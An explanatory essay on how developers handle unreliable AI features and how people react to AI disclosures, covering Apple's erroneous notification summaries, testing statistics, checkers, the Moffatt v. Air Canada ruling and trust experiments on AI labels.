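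Getting people to rely less on AI is easier than getting them to rely on it only when it is right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people got a language model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

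Citations help by making answers faster to check. At a 9% error rate, a two-minute check saves time on average only if an error would waste more than about 22 minutes. If a link leads straight to the right passage and cuts the check to 20 seconds, that threshold drops to about 4 minutes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI-generated answers with the help of a full document, a few retrieved passages, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality.

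The AI's explanation also made participants fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse. In an experiment with a question-answering app, Kim and colleagues (2025) similarly found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is probably because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without giving the reader an independent way to check it.

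But a citation is little use to someone who doesn't open it. In *The Decision to Verify*, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited. The search button beside the chatbot probably drew some participants away from those links, but people who had a source in front of them still mostly visited other pages or none at all.

General warnings have the weakest record of the approaches that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, a message that AI is an unreliable source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. More specific information worked better. When researchers described the kinds of cases where an AI tended to fail, people became better at catching its errors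 in three different tasks.

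## How developers respond to unreliable features

### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries showed iPhone users a false headline about Luigi Mangione under the BBC's name and beside its logo. The BBC complained to Apple that month. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. The errors continued, and heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* mentions alerts that wrongly announced a darts world champion and reported that a tennis player had come out.

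Apple did not reply to the BBC until January 2025, when it promised an update that would make clear which alerts AI had summarised. Critics thought this inadequate, and later that month Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, as BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics to distinguish them from ordinary alerts. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* reports that the same update also added a warning about errors when people turn the summaries on and a way to turn them off for a single app from the lock screen. The update also switched on Apple Intelligence automatically on compatible phones, so more people probably received summaries from other apps even though Apple had suspended them for news and entertainment.

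The errors harmed the BBC as well as its readers. Someone who saw the Mangione alert could reasonably blame the BBC, which had not written it and could not correct it on anyone's phone. Readers could turn the summaries off, but the BBC could not do it for them. When users blame someone else for an error, the developer has less commercial reason to fix it and may not hear about it, because the complaints go to the wrong company. The BBC was large enough to get Apple to respond, but a local newspaper might not have been.

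Apple brought back the news summaries in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users now choose which categories of app to summarise, and only news has a warning. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes it: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The test version also let people report concerns about a summary, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Each summarised news alert now has a footer that reads "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Of these changes, the footer helps the BBC most, because it tells readers that Apple's software wrote the summary.

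Apple has not explained what it changed in the model. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* says its reporter used to see about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the feature returned. If errors had continued at that rate, four weeks without any would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of improvement. But the reporter could count only the errors they noticed, and noticing a false headline usually requires opening the story.

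Apple's summary model still adds details that its source doesn't support. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that the model invented an association in 15% of 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that the researchers ran the model through Apple's interface for app developers. The rate for ordinary alerts is probably much lower.

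### Why these features are hard to test

Apple has more money and engineers than almost any other developer, and it still released a feature that rewrote headlines wrongly. Part of the reason is that the usual way of testing software works badly for AI features. Developers normally specify the output that a given input should produce and treat any difference as a fault. But the same email can be summarised well in many different ways, and people may disagree about whether a particular summary is good.

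*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who build AI features at Microsoft. One said the hardest question was "What is a bug?", which the team had argued about many times. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same from 19 people who build AI products elsewhere. One, who works on voice interfaces for cars, described tests in which the AI did something only roughly related to what the user had asked for. The engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the AI had done exactly what they wanted.

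An AI feature's output can also change from one attempt to the next. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main difficulties of testing such software, along with changes that a model's supplier makes without notice. Its evidence comes from 99 reports by students who had built apps for a course, so it is more informative about what goes wrong than about how professionals cope. A feature that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will pass three tests of that question in a row about half the time, so a developer who sees three passes may conclude that the feature works.

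Most companies rent their models from a supplier such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When the supplier updates the model, the feature can change even if the company hasn't touched its code. One of the Microsoft managers complained that after any change to the model or prompt, "you have to go through everything again." A better model doesn't necessarily improve the feature, because developers have written their prompts and checks to suit the old model's behavior. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that some teams keep an old model running beside the new one because switching would break what they had built.

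### How many tests are enough

Even with a clear definition of an error and a model that never changes, rare errors are hard to find. Suppose a developer tries a feature 300 times and it never fails. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The test therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a rate slightly below that. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The table applies this reasoning to a hypothetical feature that produces ten million summaries a day.

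| Trials without a failure | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

At one minute per trial, 300 trials take five hours and 30,000 take 500 hours. One failure in 300 trials, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

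These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred variations on ten headlines are closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and results on tidy headlines are a poor guide to how a feature handles a stack of four alerts on different subjects. The limits also assume that the tester catches every error. If the tester misses half of them, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 apparent passes is 2%. Developers also have to restart the count when the supplier changes the model.

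Showing that a repair worked is harder still. A developer needs about 4,700 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. A team that tries fifty examples before and after changing a prompt can learn whether the change broke something badly, but not whether it halved the error rate.

Few teams test on this scale. Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed begin with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Some then test more systematically. A designer of a writing assistant ran the same prompts for different characters, read the results aloud and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues studied closely, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on feedback from users and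 experts, and on comparing the results of versions shown to different users.

### Stopping errors before anyone sees them

Grounding requires a search, which slows the response, and it can introduce errors from outdated or irrelevant pages. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, web access removed about four in ten wrong claims. Grounding could have done little for Apple's summaries, because the model already had the headlines as input and still misstated them.

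A second pass, in which the same model or another one checks the answer, adds at least the cost and delay of another run. It also blocks some correct answers. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from two hypothetical features.

| | Feature wrong 5% of the time | Feature wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers blocked | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 |
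| Right answers blocked | 95 of 950 | 99 of 990 |
| Error rate of the answers shown | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The checker greatly reduces the error rate of both features, but it blocks about two right answers for each wrong one with the worse feature and about twelve with the better one. As a feature improves, a larger share of the answers the checker blocks are right, so a developer may reasonably decide to remove the checker.

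In Pan and colleagues' case studies, every team that uses an AI checker also uses human reviewers. The checker gives each answer a confidence score, experts review the low-scoring answers, and some teams also have people review a random sample of the rest. This approach suits insurance work better than phone alerts, because no company can have an expert check every alert about a football score.

Abstaining also reduces the number of right answers. With the answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro gave 19 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and 10 fewer right ones. The safeguard is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong medicine dose obviously does that much harm, but a wrong answer to a film trivia question may not.

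The downside of withholding an AI output also depends on what the user gets instead. A chatbot that gives no answer leaves the user with nothing, but a search page without an AI summary still has its links, and a phone can show the original headline instead of a summary. Withholding summaries therefore had little downside for Apple, at least when there was only one alert to display.

### Limiting what the feature does

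In January 2025, Apple narrowed the scope of its AI summaries by suspending them for news. This stopped the false news summaries but also removed the accurate ones, and it did not prevent errors in summaries of other messages, such as one from a doctor.

Pan and colleagues found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, usually have a narrow scope. Sixteen of their 20 case-study teams fix the sequence of steps in advance. In a wider survey of systems in use or on trial, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them, so an error produces a bad report instead of a broken server. Many of these agents serve a company's own employees, unlike a summary feature on a phone, but the same reasoning applies to both. Errors compound, so if each step is 97% reliable, cutting a task from ten steps to five raises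 the chance that every step goes right from about 74% to 86%.

Developers also commonly require the user to confirm an action before the software takes it. For example, an assistant drafts an email, and the user presses send. This takes a moment each time and works only if people read what they approve. Many won't, since users who have approved fifty correct drafts have little reason to study the next one. Confirmation also works much better for some errors than for others. A user can see that an email is addressed to the wrong Maria, but a wrong date in the third paragraph looks like any other date. Confirmation doesn't help with summaries, because people use a summary by reading it, which leaves no later action to approve.

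Pan and colleagues show that developers who care about reliability choose these limits, but did not measure how many errors the limits prevent. Teams that don't use the limits may also differ in other ways, such as having an easier task.

### Sources, undo and off switches

Showing sources leaves the final check to the user. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but a large experiment on first impressions found much weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues from the University of Copenhagen and Meta showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong dose began at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The screenshot also showed sources, one of several signs of how confident the AI was, both, or neither.

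Showing extra information with the answer changed how much people trusted it only slightly, and often not at all compared with showing the answer alone. The differences between the displays disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't read the sources, which is the main way sources would help. The experiment therefore tests whether sources make an answer look better, but not whether they help people catch errors.

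The results for confidence marks are more worrying, because the marks affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Answers marked as high-confidence were rated 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong answers. The high-confidence mark raised ratings of wrong answers as well as right ones. A developer who adds such marks has to make sure they are accurate, which requires the same large tests as before. People also disagree about what the marks mean. In interviews for the same study, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and one participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

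Warren and colleagues found that trust fell by 1.42 points on average when people learned that an answer was wrong, and rose by only 0.45 when they learned that it was right. Trust fell more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after one given with low confidence, and the researchers recommend erring on the side of low confidence.

Undo helps when a feature changes something, such as a document or a photo. The developer has to keep the earlier version and make it easy to find. Undo may also make people more willing to use the feature, if Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about algorithms that users can modify applies here. But it depends on the user noticing the error in time, and some actions can't be reversed. For example, undo can't take back an email that the recipient has read or make a person forget a false headline.

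An off switch costs little to build, though the company may lose users of a feature it has promoted heavily. It protects people who already distrust the feature, but those who have not noticed its errors have no reason to turn it off. One reader who commented on MacRumors' report had turned off all Apple's summaries after they left out critical information from messages. The summaries had saved no time, because the reader no longer believed them and read every message in full. The switch worked well for that reader, but a news organisation could not use it to stop summaries from appearing under its name on other people's phones.

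Neither van der Maden and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues measured how undo or an off switch affects the number of harmful errors. A company could test the switch by displaying it prominently on half of its users' phones and comparing complaints between the two groups, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a feature goes first to employees or volunteers and later to everyone. The developers Pan and colleagues interviewed often start inside the company, where errors do less damage and an expert is nearby. The main drawback is delay, which companies dislike when their rivals are releasing similar features. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, told the BBC that technology firms feel "a huge imperative" to be first.

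Releasing a feature to volunteers first can reveal rare errors before they reach most users. Suppose a summary feature makes a serious error once in 10,000 summaries, and each user gets 30 summaries a day. Ten thousand volunteers would see about 30 serious errors a day, while ten million users would see 30,000. If volunteers notice and report one error in 50, the developer gets about four reports a week, enough to reveal a problem that 300 tests would almost certainly have missed.

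However, people who volunteer to install test versions of phone software tend to know more about technology than ordinary users and are more likely to expect faults. Apple's news summaries went through a test version of iOS 26 before Apple brought them back, but that doesn't show how much the testing contributed to the apparent improvement.

### What developers worry about

Developers of AI features are aware that reliability is a problem. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

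Many developers also don't know what to do with their test results. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, 17 of whom had trouble turning results into improvements. One team scored how well its chatbot's answers were grounded in customers' documents, a measure it had picked partly because its members objected to it least. When the person responsible asked what would happen if the score came out at 0.5, the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score.

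This is partly a technical problem. A low score may come from the prompt, the search, the model or a combination, and each has settings that affect the others. Another interviewee said finding the cause can require a new set of tests. Time and money also matter. The same person said that when testers report a problem late in a project, the response is "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The interviews show that a company can know about an error and release the feature anyway, but nineteen are too few to show how common this is, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to researchers.

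The survey at Microsoft supports the same conclusion, although fewer than 3% of the people invited responded and only 182 answers concerned language models. About 77% agreed that manual testing is a burden, and about 66% agreed that tests run by AI are unreliable. Van der Maden and colleagues appear to misread the 77% figure, citing it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

Developers also use AI, and they can often check its work by running the code. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked 14,304 developers how much they trust the output of AI tools at work. The largest group, 48%, trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks. 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% don't trust it for most work.

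Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that 87% now have some trust in AI output, a "huge increase" from 31% a year earlier. The answer options changed between the two surveys, so the figures aren't comparable. A developer who checks everything could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The sample is also not random. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

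Developers seem to use AI cautiously. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. They rely on it more where they can catch its errors and where those errors do little harm, which is close to calibrated trust.

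In the same survey, 93% wanted AI answers to cite their sources, including 52% who called this very important and 14% who called it only "somewhat important". The site has an interest in the subject, since AI tools draw on its answers without always giving credit. The responses concern tools that developers use themselves, and the survey did not cover whether they hold the features they build for others to the same standard.

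### Who pays for an error

In most cases, nobody compensates the user for a wrong answer. A visitor sent to a closed museum, for example, loses an afternoon. The best-known exception is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, according to Skift (2024). When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

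The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means roughly that the airline failed to take the reasonable care it owed its customer to give accurate information, and that this caused him a loss. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* quotes the tribunal holding the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told customers. The link didn't excuse the airline because, as Business Law Today explains, the tribunal held that a customer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

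On this reasoning, showing a source does not transfer responsibility to the user, at least when the source is another page on the company's own site. Apple's warning to "verify information" conflicts with the ruling because it leaves readers to do the checking that the ruling assigns to the company.

The *Moffatt* decision has influenced commentators more than its legal standing would suggest. GZERO Media called it the work of a judge in a court, but Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision. Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably wouldn't be written in small claims court. Even so, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a later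 article on companies' liability for what their chatbots tell customers, treats *Moffatt* as the point when the legal risk became clear.

Moffatt also had an unusually strong case. He had dealt directly with the company, kept a record of the chatbot's answer, acted on it and lost a specific amount of money. Someone who reads a false search summary has usually paid nothing and kept no copy. The BBC's loss was to its reputation, which is hard to measure in money, and it was not Apple's customer as Moffatt was Air Canada's. The search user and the BBC would probably each need a different legal argument from Moffatt's.

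Small claims also give companies only a weak reason to improve. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 customers wrong information in a year, and one in a thousand of them goes to a tribunal and wins 650 dollars. The company pays 6,500 dollars in awards, far less than the cost of employing one person to test the chatbot. Legal fees and bad publicity add to the company's losses, and the publicity surely accounted for most of Air Canada's.

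## Experiments on telling people that AI is involved

Developers who can't eliminate every error can at least tell people that they are dealing with AI, through an AI disclosure on a product's box, under an article or above a chat window. Experiments on whether disclosure raises or lowers trust have had conflicting results, partly because they tested four different messages.

| Message | Example | What people judge |
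|---|---|---|
| This product uses AI | "AI-powered" in the description of a television | The product |
| AI made this output | A line under a news article that names ChatGPT | The article |
| I used AI for this work | A professor tells students that AI graded their tests | The professor |
| This output may be wrong | A banner above a chatbot that describes its faults | The chatbot's answers |

Only an accuracy warning, such as the chatbot banner, mentions errors. People who read one of the other messages have to infer what the use of AI implies, and may conclude that the television is advanced or that the professor is lazy.

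Several of the researchers report effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. At 0.2, the two groups overlap almost completely, and the average member of the higher-scoring group scores higher than only about 58% of the other group.

### Products described as using AI

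Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes the best-known work on product labels, six experiments by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu with more than 1,000 US adults. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the term "artificial intelligence". The people who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers got the same result in all eight categories of products and services they tested, and the effect was stronger for purchases that make people nervous, such as medical devices and financial services.

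Cicek and colleagues attribute the drop to lower "emotional trust", roughly how comfortable people feel depending on the product. The university's announcement gives no effect size, so the drop could be too small to matter to a shop. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

In *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, Hollenbeck and Gursoy report that telling hotel and restaurant customers about AI can lower their trust where they expect personal contact. This later study supports the earlier result but isn't an independent replication, because Gursoy worked on both.

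Other researchers have found cases where AI attracts buyers. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people were more willing to buy from a company that used AI for moral compliance than from one that used a human. Average willingness was 5.14 for AI and 4.64 for a human in a product category with low moral risk (d = 0.42), and 4.86 and 4.48 in one with high moral risk. Cicek and colleagues compared mentioning AI with not mentioning it, so the two findings don't conflict. Buyers sometimes prefer a machine to a person, perhaps when they worry that a person would bend the rules. Results for advertising also vary. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites a study by Koning and Voorveld in which disclosure had effects in both directions.

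*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) measured actual purchases by more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. Chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when they didn't disclose that they were machines, but disclosing it at the start of the call reduced the purchase rate by about 80%. This effect is far larger than those in most questionnaire studies. However, people can easily hang up on a sales call, and many had presumably assumed that they were talking to a person.

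### A computer mouse with pretend AI

People can expect more from an AI product even if they are less keen to buy it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse in three rounds. Before one round, the researchers told the students that predictive AI would smooth and speed up the cursor. Before another, they said that AI would adjust the mouse using signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. Neither system existed, but the researchers staged a small connection error to make the set-up convincing, and no student suspected the trick.

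The researchers measured performance with Fitts' law, a standard way of scoring pointing devices that takes into account how far away and how small a target is:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance ÷ width)

A button 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken, so someone who reaches this button in 0.8 seconds scores 5 bits per second. A mouse that really helped would raise throughput, reduce misses, or both.

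| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Perceived workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale, but the students performed almost identically in all three rounds. Their ratings of workload and usability didn't improve either. They rated usability ten points lower with the pretend biosensor, but this may be a chance result, since the test better suited to the data found no significant difference. With 28 students, the experiment could have missed a small effect on performance.

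The students had been told in detail what the AI would do for them, so the promise of help, as well as the word "AI", raised their expectations. An "AI-powered" sticker is a much weaker promise. In interviews, many students nevertheless described the mouse with "predictive AI" as "smoother" or "faster". Users' praise is therefore weak evidence that an AI feature works, at least when they knew about the AI before trying it.

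von Felten and colleagues also describe earlier work that helps to explain why AI labels can both attract people and put them off. Langer and colleagues found that people judged the same system more competent when its label was "AI" rather than "computer", but in some settings they also judged it less fair and trusted it less. Leffrang and Mueller labelled an ordinary statistical model "AI", which changed what people thought of it but not how far they followed its advice.

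### False claims and hidden AI

Companies sometimes exaggerate or hide their use of AI. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested reactions to both with 401 Americans. Participants imagined choosing a health insurer that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Months later in the story, they fell ill, received less cover than they had expected, and learned whether the insurer had in fact used AI to calculate it. The table shows their average attitude to the insurer on a scale from 1 to 7.

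| | Insurer used AI | Insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

The researchers report a large penalty for hidden AI (d = 0.97), but they compared an insurer that had used AI and lied about it (2.12) with one that had done neither (3.39). Comparing the first insurer with one that used AI and admitted it better isolates the effect of the lie. That gap is 0.37 points, or a d of about 0.3. The other 0.90 points are a penalty for using AI openly. Hiding AI also made little difference to whether people would renew their policy (an average of 1.95 for the insurer that hid it and 2.04 for the one that admitted it).

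The insurer that falsely claimed to use AI scored nearly a full point lower than the one that truthfully said it didn't. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that false boasting has no effect, because the insurer that lied scored about the same as one that truthfully claimed to use AI. But a company without AI can't make that claim truthfully, so the effect of its lie should be measured against admitting that it doesn't use AI.

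Health insurance is an unusually sensitive example, because many Americans already fear that insurers use AI to refuse claims. All four insurers also disappointed the customer. People might react more mildly to a company that exaggerates the AI in its photo app, particularly if the photos look good.

### Text labelled as AI-generated

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample in this research, a panel of 3,861 British adults recruited from randomly chosen addresses. Most of these experiments rely on people who sign up for online surveys. In mid-2024 the participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

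The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on general concern about online misinformation or on support for the policy, so there is no sign that it made the article less persuasive.

The label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among participants who had first read a short introduction to generative AI. Given the average effect, this implies a drop of about 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. More than half of the people they asked in 2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI or weren't sure, so the same label might well have a smaller effect today.

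In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made the posts without AI, but some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited them. The notice lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Posts labelled "edited by AI" were rated no more credible than those labelled "generated by AI", although editing suggests a smaller role for AI.

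Long and colleagues report that people who saw the notice learned 17% less, but this misreads their own result. Their model gives a coefficient of −0.19 for the log odds of answering a question correctly, and e⁻⁰·¹⁹ is about 0.83, so the 17% fall is in the odds, not in the number of correct answers. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76% correct. The loss is about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a question on an eight-question test.

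### Short and detailed disclosures

Readers often ask for more detail than a label gives, but detail can reduce trust. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short news articles in three sessions. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, and the other group saw a paragraph describing what the AI had done, how human editors had checked it and where to report errors. The researchers excluded six people who failed to notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, despite being told to read it, which left 34 for the analysis.

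| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Chose to see the article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with a detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often with either kind of disclosure, but the increase was statistically significant only for some kinds of article. They had to use a token to see a source, and they believed they had a limited number.

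The researchers had planned to treat source-checking as a sign of distrust. In interviews, however, 22 participants said they had checked because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so some of the later checking may have happened because people had got used to the tokens. A few said they had just wanted to try the tokens.

The experiment is too small to show that a one-line label is harmless. Wang and colleagues found a drop of 4% of the scale, which would be about half a point on this trust scale, and a study of 34 people could easily miss a drop that small. The detailed version was longer and also invited readers to report errors, which may have reminded them that there could be some, making it partly an accuracy warning. Still, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version. Several of those who preferred one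 line wanted the option to open a fuller explanation, which software could easily offer.

Labels don't always make people trust a text less. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Akpinar and colleagues showed readers summaries of research papers. Readers speculated about whether AI had written the text when there was no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made them find the text more trustworthy, although they still rated fully AI-written summaries lowest. A label evidently affects readers who already suspect AI differently from readers who had assumed that a person wrote the text. The CDC's audience was in the second group, since people who saw no notice generally didn't suspect AI.

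### People who admit to using AI

Learning that someone used AI can change people's opinion of the person more than their opinion of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its creator had used AI, but thought creators who had used it were less qualified and had put in less effort.

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Those disclosing it included professors, managers, analysts and artists, as well as organisations such as investment funds. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives some of the figures. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed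 AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Ober, who works for the researchers' university, gives the number of participants as more than 5,000, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives more than 3,000 for what appear to be the same experiments. Either would be a large sample, and both statements are true if there were more than 5,000 participants.

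Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its work. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Familiarity with AI didn't remove it either, which seems to conflict with the smaller effect that Wang and colleagues found after a brief introduction to AI. The results may differ because their participants were judging an article rather than a person.

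### The legitimacy explanation

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's behaviour fits the accepted rules for their role. Students expect a professor to read their work, even if no rule requires it. A professor who has ChatGPT read it instead appears to break that expectation, and disclosing this doesn't restore their trust. The grading experiment supports this explanation. Glessmer (2025) notes in a teaching blog that students trusted the professor less for using AI than for using a teaching assistant. They evidently accepted a professor delegating grading, as long as it was to a human.

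Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into three perceptions: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the work is authentically theirs. The researchers asked 130 people to imagine a human resources manager who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 thought something about it was inappropriate, and their explanations fitted the three perceptions. Some said it wasn't common practice, while others said the manager was taking the easy route or that it was insincere.

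The fit is less impressive because the questions had already suggested some of these ideas to people. One asked how the manager's behaviour conflicted with "common practice", and another asked whether it was "sincere". The researchers also ran an experiment in which disclosure lowered trust and all three perceptions, and they found the same pattern when they repeated it. This is good evidence that disclosure lowers trust, but weaker evidence that lost legitimacy is the reason, because people who have stopped trusting someone for another reason may also rate them as less committed.

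### Getting caught

Admitting to AI use damages trust less than being found out. In *The transparency dilemma*, trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. Long and colleagues found the same pattern for an institution. One group in their experiment saw the CDC posts without a notice, then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and chosen not to disclose it. This group rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw a notice from the start. In the insurance experiment, too, the insurer that hid its AI scored 0.37 points below the one that admitted it.

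Keeping quiet can still be the better bet for someone who cares only about being trusted. The penalty for disclosure is certain, while the penalty for exposure comes only if someone finds out. Disclosure is the better choice when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > cost of disclosure

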